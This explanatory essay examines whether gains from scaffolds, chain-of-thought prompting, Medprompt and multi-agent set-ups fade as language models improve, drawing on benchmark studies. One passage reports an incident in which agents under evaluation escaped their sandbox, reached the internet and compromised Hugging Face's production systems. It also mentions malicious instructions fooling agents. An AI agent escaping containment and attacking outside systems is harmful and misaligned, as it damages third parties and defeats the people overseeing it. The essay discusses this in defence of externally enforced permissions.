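# Do gains from scaffolding and multi-step reasoning shrink as AI models improve?

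## The argument and how it can be tested

A large language model takes in text and writes more text. By itself it cannot look up a fact, run a program or keep notes from one day to the next. Engineers call the software that does this for it a scaffold, or a harness. The term covers everything around a fixed trained model (the underlying model) that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, the loop that calls the model again after each step, and any calls to other models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: an interface that turns the outside world into something the model can read, a manager that selects what enters the model's context (the text it has in view at one time), a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer that checks and restricts the work.

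A scaffold can raise a model's test score without retraining. The scaffold gain is the model's score with the scaffold minus its score in a stated simpler set-up, usually in percentage points. Some engineers and researchers argue that these gains are temporary, because a scaffold only arranges what a model already knows and a better model needs less arranging. Whether the gains last matters for measuring what AI systems can do, because a tester with a poor scaffold gets less out of a model than a later user with a good one. Evaluators call this shortfall the elicitation gap.

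### One question in four set-ups

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. One asks what device, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple first designed the remote to work with. The program was Front Row, a media player on older Macs, and the answer is the keyboard's function keys. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used this question to show how set-ups differ, with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that time, as the underlying model.

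With a bare prompt, the model answers the question straight away and gets it wrong. Next it writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before the answer. This is a sensible approach to a two-part question, but the model lacks the fact it needs, so it makes one up and carries the error into its answer.

The tool loop gives the model three actions. It can search for a Wikipedia article, which returns the first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The model writes a thought, picks an action, reads the result and repeats. In one example, the model searches for the Apple Remote and finds a mention of Front Row, then searches for Front Row, finds the function keys and finishes.

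A team of agents splits the work among several calls to a model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes the common designs. In one, a planner would split the Apple question into two steps, one worker would name the program, the next would say what controls it, and an aggregator would write the final answer. In another, two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic all work on the whole question at once. If none of the agents can search, they all draw on the same weights. The skeptic may well notice that an answer looks doubtful, but it has no outside source for the right one.

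The Apple question makes the tool loop look better than it was across HotpotQA, where PaLM got 28.7% right with the bare prompt, 29.4% with a chain of thought and 27.4% with the loop. Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to see why. Invented facts or steps made up 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of the failures with the loop. But the share of failures from reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47% with the loop, partly because the model would get stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. So the search tool stopped the model inventing facts, but the rigid routine around it added about as many errors as the tool prevented. The best score, 35.1%, came from running the loop and, if it ended without an answer, falling back on a majority vote among chains of thought.

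Even a model that finds the right program can answer incorrectly. *ALR²* (2024) reports a later attempt at the same question, in which a model had to list supporting facts before reasoning from them. The model correctly listed Front Row as the program, but added that the newer Siri Remote also works with it, and answered "Siri Remote".

### Access and procedure

The search tool gives the model access, meaning contact with data, tools or feedback it would not otherwise have. The chain of thought is a procedure, meaning a prescribed way of working, such as thinking before answering, splitting the task or taking a vote. Using the word "scaffolding" for both confuses the debate. Most working scaffolds combine the two, but Yao and Cao (2022), in a summary also titled *ReAct*, report one comparison that comes close to isolating procedure. They tested a model on ALFWorld, a text game of household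 chores. The model could act on the game world in both set-ups, but it wrote down its thoughts between actions in only one. Its success rate was 45% without the written thoughts and 71% with them.

A prompt can supply information as well as procedure, so separating prompts from tools does not fully separate procedure from access. *PROMPT* (2026), a study of how to evaluate prompts for clinical AI, includes a test on the "tumbling E", the rotated letter from eye charts. A full prompt, with an elaborate structure and a rule for decoding the letter, gave 98.6% accuracy. A plain prompt gave 74.8%, and the elaborate structure without the rule gave 50.1%. A developer who compared only the full and plain prompts would have seen a gain of 24 points and might have credited the structure, although the structure without the rule lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

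### Two claims in one argument

People who argue against scaffolds tend to make two claims together. The knowledge claim is that a scaffold cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The fading claim is that scaffold gains shrink as models improve.

Guo and colleagues apply the knowledge claim to prompts, writing that prompting addresses an "expression problem", which is how to ask, and leaves the "information problem" unsolved. The knowledge at issue is parametric knowledge, the facts stored in a model's weights and available without search or documents. The claim is hard to dispute as a claim about procedure, but it is false for scaffolds in general. The Apple question is a counterexample, because the scaffold included a Wikipedia search that supplied the missing fact.

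Tran and Kiela give the knowledge claim a mathematical form for teams of agents. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that team members pass to one another. Because the team produces M from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. It follows that the best possible guesser who sees C errs no more often than the best possible guesser who sees only M. The proof is short: whoever has C can always write the message M from it and then guess exactly as the other guesser would. *PACE* (2026) spells out two conditions for applying the bound in practice. The total budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model writes while it thinks) has to stay the same, and the single agent must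 not lose its grip on a long context. A team with outside tools, or one whose members need separate contexts, can escape the bound.

The theorem is correct, but it describes the best possible guesser, and language models fall short of that. A chain of thought also adds no outside information, since the model writes it from the question and its own weights, so by the same inequality it could never help an ideal guesser. Yet a majority vote among 21 chains of thought raised PaLM's score on HotpotQA from 28.7% to 33.4%. Similarly, two numbers determine their product, but most people still need paper for long multiplication. A model is information-limited if it fails because the needed information is absent, and compute-limited if it has the information but has not extracted the answer from it. Procedure can help a compute-limited model without supplying new facts.

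The claim that gains fade as models improve assumes that a stronger model does on its own what a weaker one did only with a scaffold. This reasoning doesn't depend on missing knowledge. The two claims can even have opposite implications. If a procedure is only as good as the knowledge it works on, a model with more knowledge should gain more from it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates the conflict. Let k be the chance that the AI model has the knowledge a question needs, r its chance of answering correctly given that knowledge, and s the same chance with a procedural scaffold. We assume the AI model always fails without the knowledge. The bare score is then kr, the score with the scaffold is ks, and the gain is k(s − r). The last column gives the gain in log-odds, a scale explained below.

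| Model | k | r | s | Bare score | With scaffold | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.67 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 35% | 56% | 21 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 87.4% | 90.3% | about 3 | 0.29 |

The knowledge claim holds for all three models, because no procedure can lift the score above k. The fading claim fails between the weak and middling models. The scaffold adds the same 0.3 to the chance of success wherever a model has the facts, and the middling model has them more often, so its overall gain is larger. The fading claim holds between the middling and strong models, because the strong model does nearly everything on its own that the scaffold makes weaker models do. A researcher who compared only the middling model with one of the other two could therefore find that gains grow or shrink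 with capability, depending on which one they chose.

Yao and colleagues saw something like the early rise in real models. With the smaller PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, the tool loop was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, because those models struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. With PaLM-540B, the loop beat the version that acts without writing thoughts and came within two points of the other two methods.

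Gains from access follow a different curve, fading quickly on questions whose answers models come to learn in training. Suppose a search tool raises k to 0.9, with r and s both at 0.9. A model that started at k = 0.3 goes from 27% to 81%, a gain of 54 points. A model that started at k = 0.85 goes from 76.5% to 81%, a gain of 4.5 points. But training can't teach a model this morning's news, the contents of a company's private files, or whether the program it has just written crashes. On those questions, k stays near zero for every model without the tool, and the gain depends on how well the model uses what it finds. If the tool raises k from 0 to 0.9, a model with r = 0.4 gains 36 points and a model with r = 0.9 gains 81.

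The toy model is crude because it ignores lucky guesses and treats each fact as either known or missing, when an AI model may have learned a fact but fail to recall it.

### Ceilings, scales and baselines

A model that scores 90% cannot gain more than 10 points, so gains measured in points must shrink near the top of a test, even if the scaffold works as well as ever. One remedy is to measure in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a success rate p, which does not compress differences near 0% or 100%. A rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, and so does a rise from 90% to 95.3%. The first gain is 20 points and the second is about 5, but both are 0.81 in log-odds. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses this scale on the grounds that a step from 94% to 95% often represents more underlying capability than a one-point step near the middle.

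In the toy model, the strong system gains about a seventh as much as the middling one in percentage points, but about a third as much in log-odds, which remove the effect of the ceiling on scores. The ceiling therefore exaggerates the decline in gains but doesn't fully explain it.

Log-odds also have problems. Near 100%, a single question changes them a lot. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right to 99 adds 0.70, almost as much as going from 40% to 60%. The true ceiling may also be below 100%, and no formula can correct for that unless the ceiling has been measured. In the transcripts that Yao and colleagues read, 28% to 29% of the "failures" were right answers that did not match the wording of the answer key.

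The measured gain also depends on the baseline. On HotpotQA, the ReAct loop scored 1.3 points lower than the bare prompt but 1.7 points higher than the version that acts without thinking. The best mixture of loop and voting gained 6.4 points over the bare prompt but only 1.7 over voting with no tools. Each comparison is legitimate, but each would leave a reader with a different opinion of scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their own results are relative to one general-purpose scaffold that already has tools, and that many of the scaffolds they assess would look far better against a baseline without tool calls.

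Baselines also change over time. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought by default, so it does with a bare prompt what needed special prompting in 2022. If a later study of such a model finds little gain from adding "think step by step", its baseline already includes the reasoning that the phrase was meant to prompt.

### Who expects scaffolds to fade, and who does not

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, gives the fullest account of fading. In this account, developers train a model inside its harness until it learns to do what part of the harness did, then delete that part and move on to the next thing the model cannot do. This is absorption, which means training a model to do by itself what a scaffold used to make it do. One of McAteer's examples is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI trained to condense its own working record so that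 it could continue past its context limit. Another is Anthropic's deletion of 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code, and that teams who treat theirs as permanent will spend a year removing it. Both arguments are related to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computation tend to overtake hand-built ones.

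In the toy model, absorption raises r towards s. Yao and colleagues provide early evidence that this mechanism works. They took 3,000 transcripts in which the tool loop had reached a correct answer and trained smaller models on them. After this training, the loop went from the worst method to the best, and the tuned 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model. The tuned model still had to call Wikipedia, because it had learned to search but had not absorbed the encyclopedia's contents.

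The deleted instructions are weaker evidence. They suggest that some of the text no longer helped, but McAteer gives no scores from before and after the deletion, and Anthropic did not delete the tools or the control loop.

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They think it less likely that future models will build whatever tools they need on the spot. They present this as a personal view and give no argument for it. They come closest to one in a separate discussion of whether scaffolds will make the AI industry more concentrated, where they speculate that scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, that scaffolds will increasingly run complicated ensembles of models on longer tasks, and that a developer may benefit from tuning a model and its scaffold to each other. If any of this is right, scaffolds would probably continue to matter.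 Their leaderboard data cover too little time to show a trend.

McAteer and Gundlach and colleagues both discuss tuning a model and its harness together, as Anthropic can do by training Claude inside Claude Code. McAteer expects this to make the harness dispensable, while Gundlach and colleagues suggest it might make the two stronger together than either would be with a different model or harness. In the toy model, they differ over whether such training mostly raises r or mostly raises s. Only a comparison of the trained model with and without its harness would show which. Guo and colleagues take a position somewhere between these views. They expect training to move planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, but they also expect a harness to remain, and they leave open how the work will be divided between the two.

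Both camps can agree that permissions are an exception. McAteer grants that if a model absorbed its own permissions, they would no longer exist. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026), an article for the software company Red Hat, mainly argues that capabilities move into the model, while permissions, sandboxing and policy must be enforced from outside. It opens with an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at a frontier laboratory escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Red Hat explains elsewhere that if the operating system enforces the limits, they still apply when a malicious instruction fools the agent, because the agent's own code does not control them.

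That argument seems right, but it isn't about scaffold gains. Developers add permission gates for security, not to raise benchmark scores, so a harness could stay large even if its contribution to the score fell to zero.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes the scaffold while keeping at least the underlying model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the grading the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a recent example. It tested three scaffolds, each with the same five models and three attempts per question, and its plan was registered in advance. The claim under test determines what else has to stay fixed.

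A test of procedure should give both sides the same tools and documents. It should also match test-time compute, the computation spent while answering, because otherwise a team of agents may win only by writing more. Tran and Kiela match the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts or final answers. But they found that with Gemini 2.5, a single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested budget, while a team with the same nominal budget produced more of it because it made more calls.

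To find out which part of a scaffold produces the gain, researchers need a control with the same format but none of the content, like the eye-chart prompt without its rule. *Beyond Direct Gains*, by He, Dai and colleagues, used such a control to test hints on 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems. It compared no hint, an empty block formatted like a hint, a helpful hint, a misleading hint and a hint with a wrong fact. The helpful hints beat the empty block by 1.22 points on average.

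Testing whether gains fade requires running the same pair of set-ups on both weak and strong models, using tasks where neither group scores near 0% or 100%, and reporting the gains in both percentage points and log-odds. A scaffold built for last year's model may limit this year's, so keeping it fixed can make gains appear to fade when they would not with a retuned scaffold. Retuning for each model avoids this problem but changes both the model and the scaffold at once. Gundlach and colleagues face the same choice with leaderboards. They recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best of several if the aim is to find a system's maximum.

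## Prompting techniques: chain of thought and Medprompt

A few lines of prompt text are the easiest scaffold to keep fixed while models change. The best-studied example is telling the model to reason in steps before answering. Researchers have tested this on models from 2022 to 2026, and the gain from it rose and then mostly fell.

### At first only large models gained

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two prompts that place examples before each question. Each example in the standard prompt gives a question and its answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt adds the steps in between. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, for three model families (the GPT-3 sizes are presumed).

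| Model | Size (parameters) | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
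| PaLM | 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains from chain of thought at around 100 billion parameters, although the technique had already tripled PaLM-62B's score. The gain also grew in log-odds, from 1.39 for PaLM-62B to 1.80 for PaLM-540B. So in 2022 the gain was larger for stronger models, the opposite of the claim that it fades as models improve.

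The small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. Asked how many six-inch pieces can be cut from a four-foot wire, PaLM-62B multiplied four by six and answered 24, while PaLM-540B converted the wire to 48 inches and answered 8. Writing out the steps only helps a model that can get most of them right. In the toy model's terms, s (the chance of success with the scaffold) rose faster than r (the chance without it).

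Two controls suggest that the gain came from the model using its intermediate results. In the first, LaMDA-137B wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content. It scored 6.4%, about the same as with the standard prompt. In the second, it wrote its reasoning after the answer and scored 6.1%. If the reasoning examples had only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped in that order too.

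Results from 2022 already suggested how the gain might later disappear. Chain of thought made no difference on problems the model could already solve in one go. PaLM-540B scored 94.1% on problems that needed a single operation, with or without chain of thought. On a set of multi-step problems, chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

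By 2024 people were using chain of thought for almost everything. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined whether it should be used so widely. They screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets.

In the published comparisons, the average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing a path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count that difference in favor of chain of thought, because it used more computation.

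They then split the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This is a crude way to identify mathematical questions, but questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. Across 13 datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 pairings of a model with a dataset showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on MMLU or its harder successor.

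A further experiment separated planning from calculation. The models first wrote a plan for each problem, as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. They then either answered straight from the plan, worked through it in steps, or had software execute it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through the plan helped more, and using software did best in most settings. Chain of thought seems to help mainly by carrying out calculations, though slowly and slightly unreliably.

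This fits the knowledge claim fairly well. A question that depends on one fact leaves little to calculate, so a procedure adds little, although models trained to reason have since gained on some simple factual questions too. But the meta-analysis compares kinds of task and pools models of different strengths, so it provides little evidence about whether the gains shrink as models improve.

### The Wharton test of 2025

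*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton business school report, compared ordinary models with reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Eight models answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly without thinking, the instruction "Think step by step", and no instruction.

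All five non-reasoning models scored higher on average when told to think step by step than when told to answer directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less, and GPT-4o-mini gained the least, at 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the three reasoning models, o4-mini gained 3.1 points and o3-mini gained 2.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

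The extra reasoning made ordinary models take 35% to 600% longer, or 5 to 15 more seconds per question. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, but this added 10 to 20 seconds because they were slower to begin with.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right on all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three non-reasoning models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions, even though its average score rose. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 13.1 points.

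Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls because even rare errors sharply lower the stricter measure. Suppose a model always gets a question right when it answers directly, but gets it wrong one time in a hundred when it reasons in steps. Its average drops by only one point, but its chance of 25 right answers in a row drops from 100% to 78%. If reasoning also raises accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60%, the overall average goes up, but the model still almost never passes the strict test on that question. Step-by-step prompting could therefore be a bad choice for someone who needs the same right answer every time.

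The gains for ordinary models also depend on the baseline, because those models were told not to think in the direct condition. Many of them reason briefly by default, and for such models Meincke and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. So by 2025, much of the measured gain came from comparing against models that had been told not to do what they would otherwise have done. The reasoning models probably reasoned even in the baseline, whatever the prompt requested, so the instruction could add little.

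### Medprompt, step by step

Medical exams are a harder test for prompting techniques because they demand a lot of knowledge. The Microsoft study *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tried prompting instead of special medical training, which many researchers at the time assumed a general model would need to do well on these exams. Its method, Medprompt, prepares a library of examples and then uses it to answer each new question.

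To build the library, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question in a training set. The software discards the examples with wrong answers. For the rest, it stores the question, the reasoning and the answer, along with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents what the question is about.

When a new question arrives, the software finds the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then reasons through the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software picks the most common answer. Shuffling the options matters because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in the list, regardless of content.

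On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Component | Gain on MedQA, in points |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 2.2 |
| Chain of thought written by GPT-4 | 3.4 |
| Vote over shuffled options | 2.2 |

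They caution that these figures depend on the order in which they added the components. The two headline scores may also come from different versions of GPT-4, since the follow-up study attributes the 81.4% to the first release and says Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. The component figures, which add up to 7.8 points, are therefore the safer measure of the gain.

Overfitting does not seem to explain Medprompt's results. Nori and colleagues hid a fifth of every dataset until they had finished designing the method, and Medprompt scored slightly higher on the hidden questions (91.3% on average) than on the rest (90.6%). The method also helped outside medicine. It added 7.3 points on average over a plain prompt in exams on subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets.

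Medprompt is mostly procedure, although it searches a library. The library contains only questions that GPT-4 had already answered correctly, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote, so apart from some lucky guesses it holds little that the model did not know. In a test without voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with ones written by clinicians. Medprompt therefore removed nearly half of GPT-4's errors on MedQA while adding hardly any medical knowledge. The knowledge claim is true of Medprompt, in that it could not supply missing facts, but many of the errors had another cause.

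### How o1-preview did with a plain prompt

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on the same exams. With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt.

GPT-4 with Medprompt still beat o1-preview on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, 95.8% to 93.6%. But memorised questions can't explain o1-preview's overall lead, because it also did well on a Japanese medical licensing exam held after its training data ended, scoring 98.2% against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

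People sometimes cite this study as evidence that o1-preview made Medprompt useless. The headline comparison can't support that, because it changes the model and the scaffold together. Nori and colleagues also tried Medprompt's ingredients on o1-preview itself, and the results differed by ingredient:

- Asking for a chain of thought had become unnecessary, and OpenAI advised against it.
- Adding example questions lowered the score on MedQA and did slight harm on average across the exams.
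- Voting over shuffled options raised the score on every exam.

Of the three ingredients, voting remained useful, one became redundant and one became mildly harmful. Voting probably still helped because even a model that reasons well makes some random errors, which a vote can cancel. But it was expensive. On MedQA, GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 to run and reached 92% accuracy, while o1-preview with a five-way vote cost about $500 and reached 96%. There was also little room for further gains. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, and Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had reached the highest score the test allows.

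### What changed between the models

OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Nori and colleagues conclude that this training had begun to "internalize the principles behind prompt engineering". This is absorption, because the chain of thought that Medprompt elicited through the prompt became part of the model's trained behavior.

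The case is much weaker evidence that scaffold gains fade because models know more. o1-preview may well have known more medicine than GPT-4, but the comparison can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of its training in reasoning. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4 but lacks this training, allows a rough estimate of each effect. With plain prompts and no examples, GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA, GPT-4o 84.4% and o1-preview 96.0%. Only o1-preview, the model trained to reason, passed Medprompt's score without any help. Medprompt still helped GPT-4o, raising its score from about 88% with a few examples to about 92%. On GPT-4, chain of thought and voting had together added 5.6 points. Medprompt's gain was apparently somewhat smaller on the better general model, probably in part because its scores were closer to the ceiling.

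Evidence from o1-preview also suggests that reasoning still mattered. In one prompt, Nori and colleagues pleaded with the model for a quick answer, and in another they told it to take all the time it needed. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens and, on the whole, higher accuracy, even though the model's knowledge was the same in both cases.

The study that best separates the effects of training from those of knowledge used much smaller models. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models that comes in two versions. One was trained only to continue text, and the other was also trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). At each size, the two versions have the same design and initial training, so their knowledge should be similar. The table shows the share of 164 short Python problems that each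 version solved with a direct prompt and with "Think step by step" added.

| Size | Version | Direct | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untuned | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| 7B | Untuned | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 |
| 14B | Untuned | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 |
| 1.5B | Instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| 7B | Instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| 14B | Instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |

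Among the untuned models, the gain grew with size, as Wei and colleagues also found. Tuning nearly eliminated the gain. The ceiling explains only part of this drop, since the gain at 14B also falls in log-odds, from 1.45 to 0.20. The larger model was better at using the request, but tuning had made the request mostly unnecessary.

Instruction tuning is not the same as training to reason, however, and some of the gain from step-by-step prompting that it replaced came only from helping the model finish its answers. At 1.5B, the untuned model often rambled until it hit the 512-token limit, and the step-by-step prompt made it finish sooner. The same prompt made the tuned model write longer explanations, and the share of its answers cut off by the limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. But truncation can't fully explain the tuned model's decline, because its success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3% even among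 answers that fit within the limit. In a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, the prompt had no significant effect on either the tuned or the untuned version.

Reasoning still improves current models' performance. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, notes that every frontier model now reasons and that users can often set how much. It cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model whose average on eight reasoning benchmarks rises from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting goes from 25 to 100, with about 2.5 times as much output. The user now gets this gain from a setting instead of a prompt.

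### Tests published in 2026

Several groups have retested the old prompting techniques this year, though often on two-year-old models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. It added only 2.3 points each for Qwen2.5-7B and Mathstral-7B, which had more training in mathematics. Llama's gain is also larger in log-odds, at 0.75 against 0.25 for Qwen and 0.18 for Mathstral. In 2022, chain of thought had lowered the accuracy of models this size, so the threshold that Wei and colleagues found did not really depend on the number of parameters.

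Worked examples in the style of 2022 now lowered scores. Mathstral scored 83.8% with only the question and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract such models by making them imitate an unfamiliar style. When Mathstral wrote the examples itself, it nearly matched its score without examples. Developers still use the worked-example prompt as a standard baseline, and a baseline that lowers the model's score makes any new technique look better.

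Grading can distort these comparisons even more. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the grader looked for the dataset's special answer format, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for just its final number. A reader could mistake the first score for a collapse in reasoning.

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on Python functions from real projects. In one prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In another, called contrastive chain of thought, they added two good worked examples and two with scrambled reasoning. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 195 functions the models solved with each prompt than with a plain one, averaged over three runs.

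| Older → newer model | Step-by-step request | Contrastive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large | +6.7 → −3.0 | +4.3 → +9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | −1.0 → −1.7 | +6.7 → +7.7 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | −2.3 → −1.0 | −3.7 → +4.7 |

The bare request helped only the oldest Mistral model. The contrastive examples helped every newer model more than they had helped its predecessor. This may be because examples carry information about the task, such as what the function should return, that a better model can use. But the benefit of ordinary examples without the reasoning fell from 8.3 functions for GPT-3.5 to 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of these differences are also only a few functions, and the Mistral pair compares a 7B model with a 123B one, so the two differ greatly in size as well as version.

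The best test on recent models gave more mixed results. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) gave 16 models 350 quantum-programming tasks under seven prompting set-ups. Chain of thought was the best set-up for GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but it lowered the scores of the other 13. Its average score was 56.3%, compared with 57.8% for a prompt with five examples.

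The developers of two of the three winners describe them as tuned for reasoning. Absorption alone doesn't explain this, because it implies that the request should make no difference to reasoning models. Perhaps the request makes these models reason for longer, as the patient prompt did for o1-preview. The framework's standard instructions also call for only code, with no explanation, and models may differ in how they handle an added request to reason. In any case, a prompt that makes most current models perform worse can still be the best choice for some of the strongest.

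*What Survives the Next Model?* (Mozumder, 2026) tests whole techniques from software-engineering research, many of them far more elaborate than a line in a prompt. It compares each published technique with a newer model given a single, automatically generated prompt. For between 37% and 63% of the papers, the newer model beat a technique published only a year earlier. Techniques for writing or repairing code were the easiest to replace.

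This is strong evidence that a team choosing between building a scaffold and waiting a year should often wait. It is weaker evidence about scaffold gains, because the old technique ran only on the old model. The technique might still add something on the new model, as voting did on o1-preview. Mozumder expects newer models to amplify techniques that give the model additional insight into the problem.

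## Longer reasoning on factual questions without search

Medical exams test both recall and reasoning, so a model that thinks for longer has something to work out. A question about who won a certain award in 2010 tests almost only recall, so the knowledge claim should hold best for questions of that kind. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) makes the strongest case for the claim. It tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, giving them increasing amounts of time to think but no search tool or documents.

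The questions came from three benchmarks. SimpleQA asks for single obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric is closer to what people type into a search engine ("highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES questions require several facts and some reasoning, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Zhao and colleagues lengthened the models' reasoning in different ways. They raised the effort setting for GPT-5, o4-mini and several others, and the thinking-token budget for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They prompted most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A grading model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.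 Its grades matched those of human graders on 298 of 300 sampled cases.

Most models' accuracy barely changed with longer reasoning. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning became nearly three times as long, and its accuracy rose by less than two points. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort.

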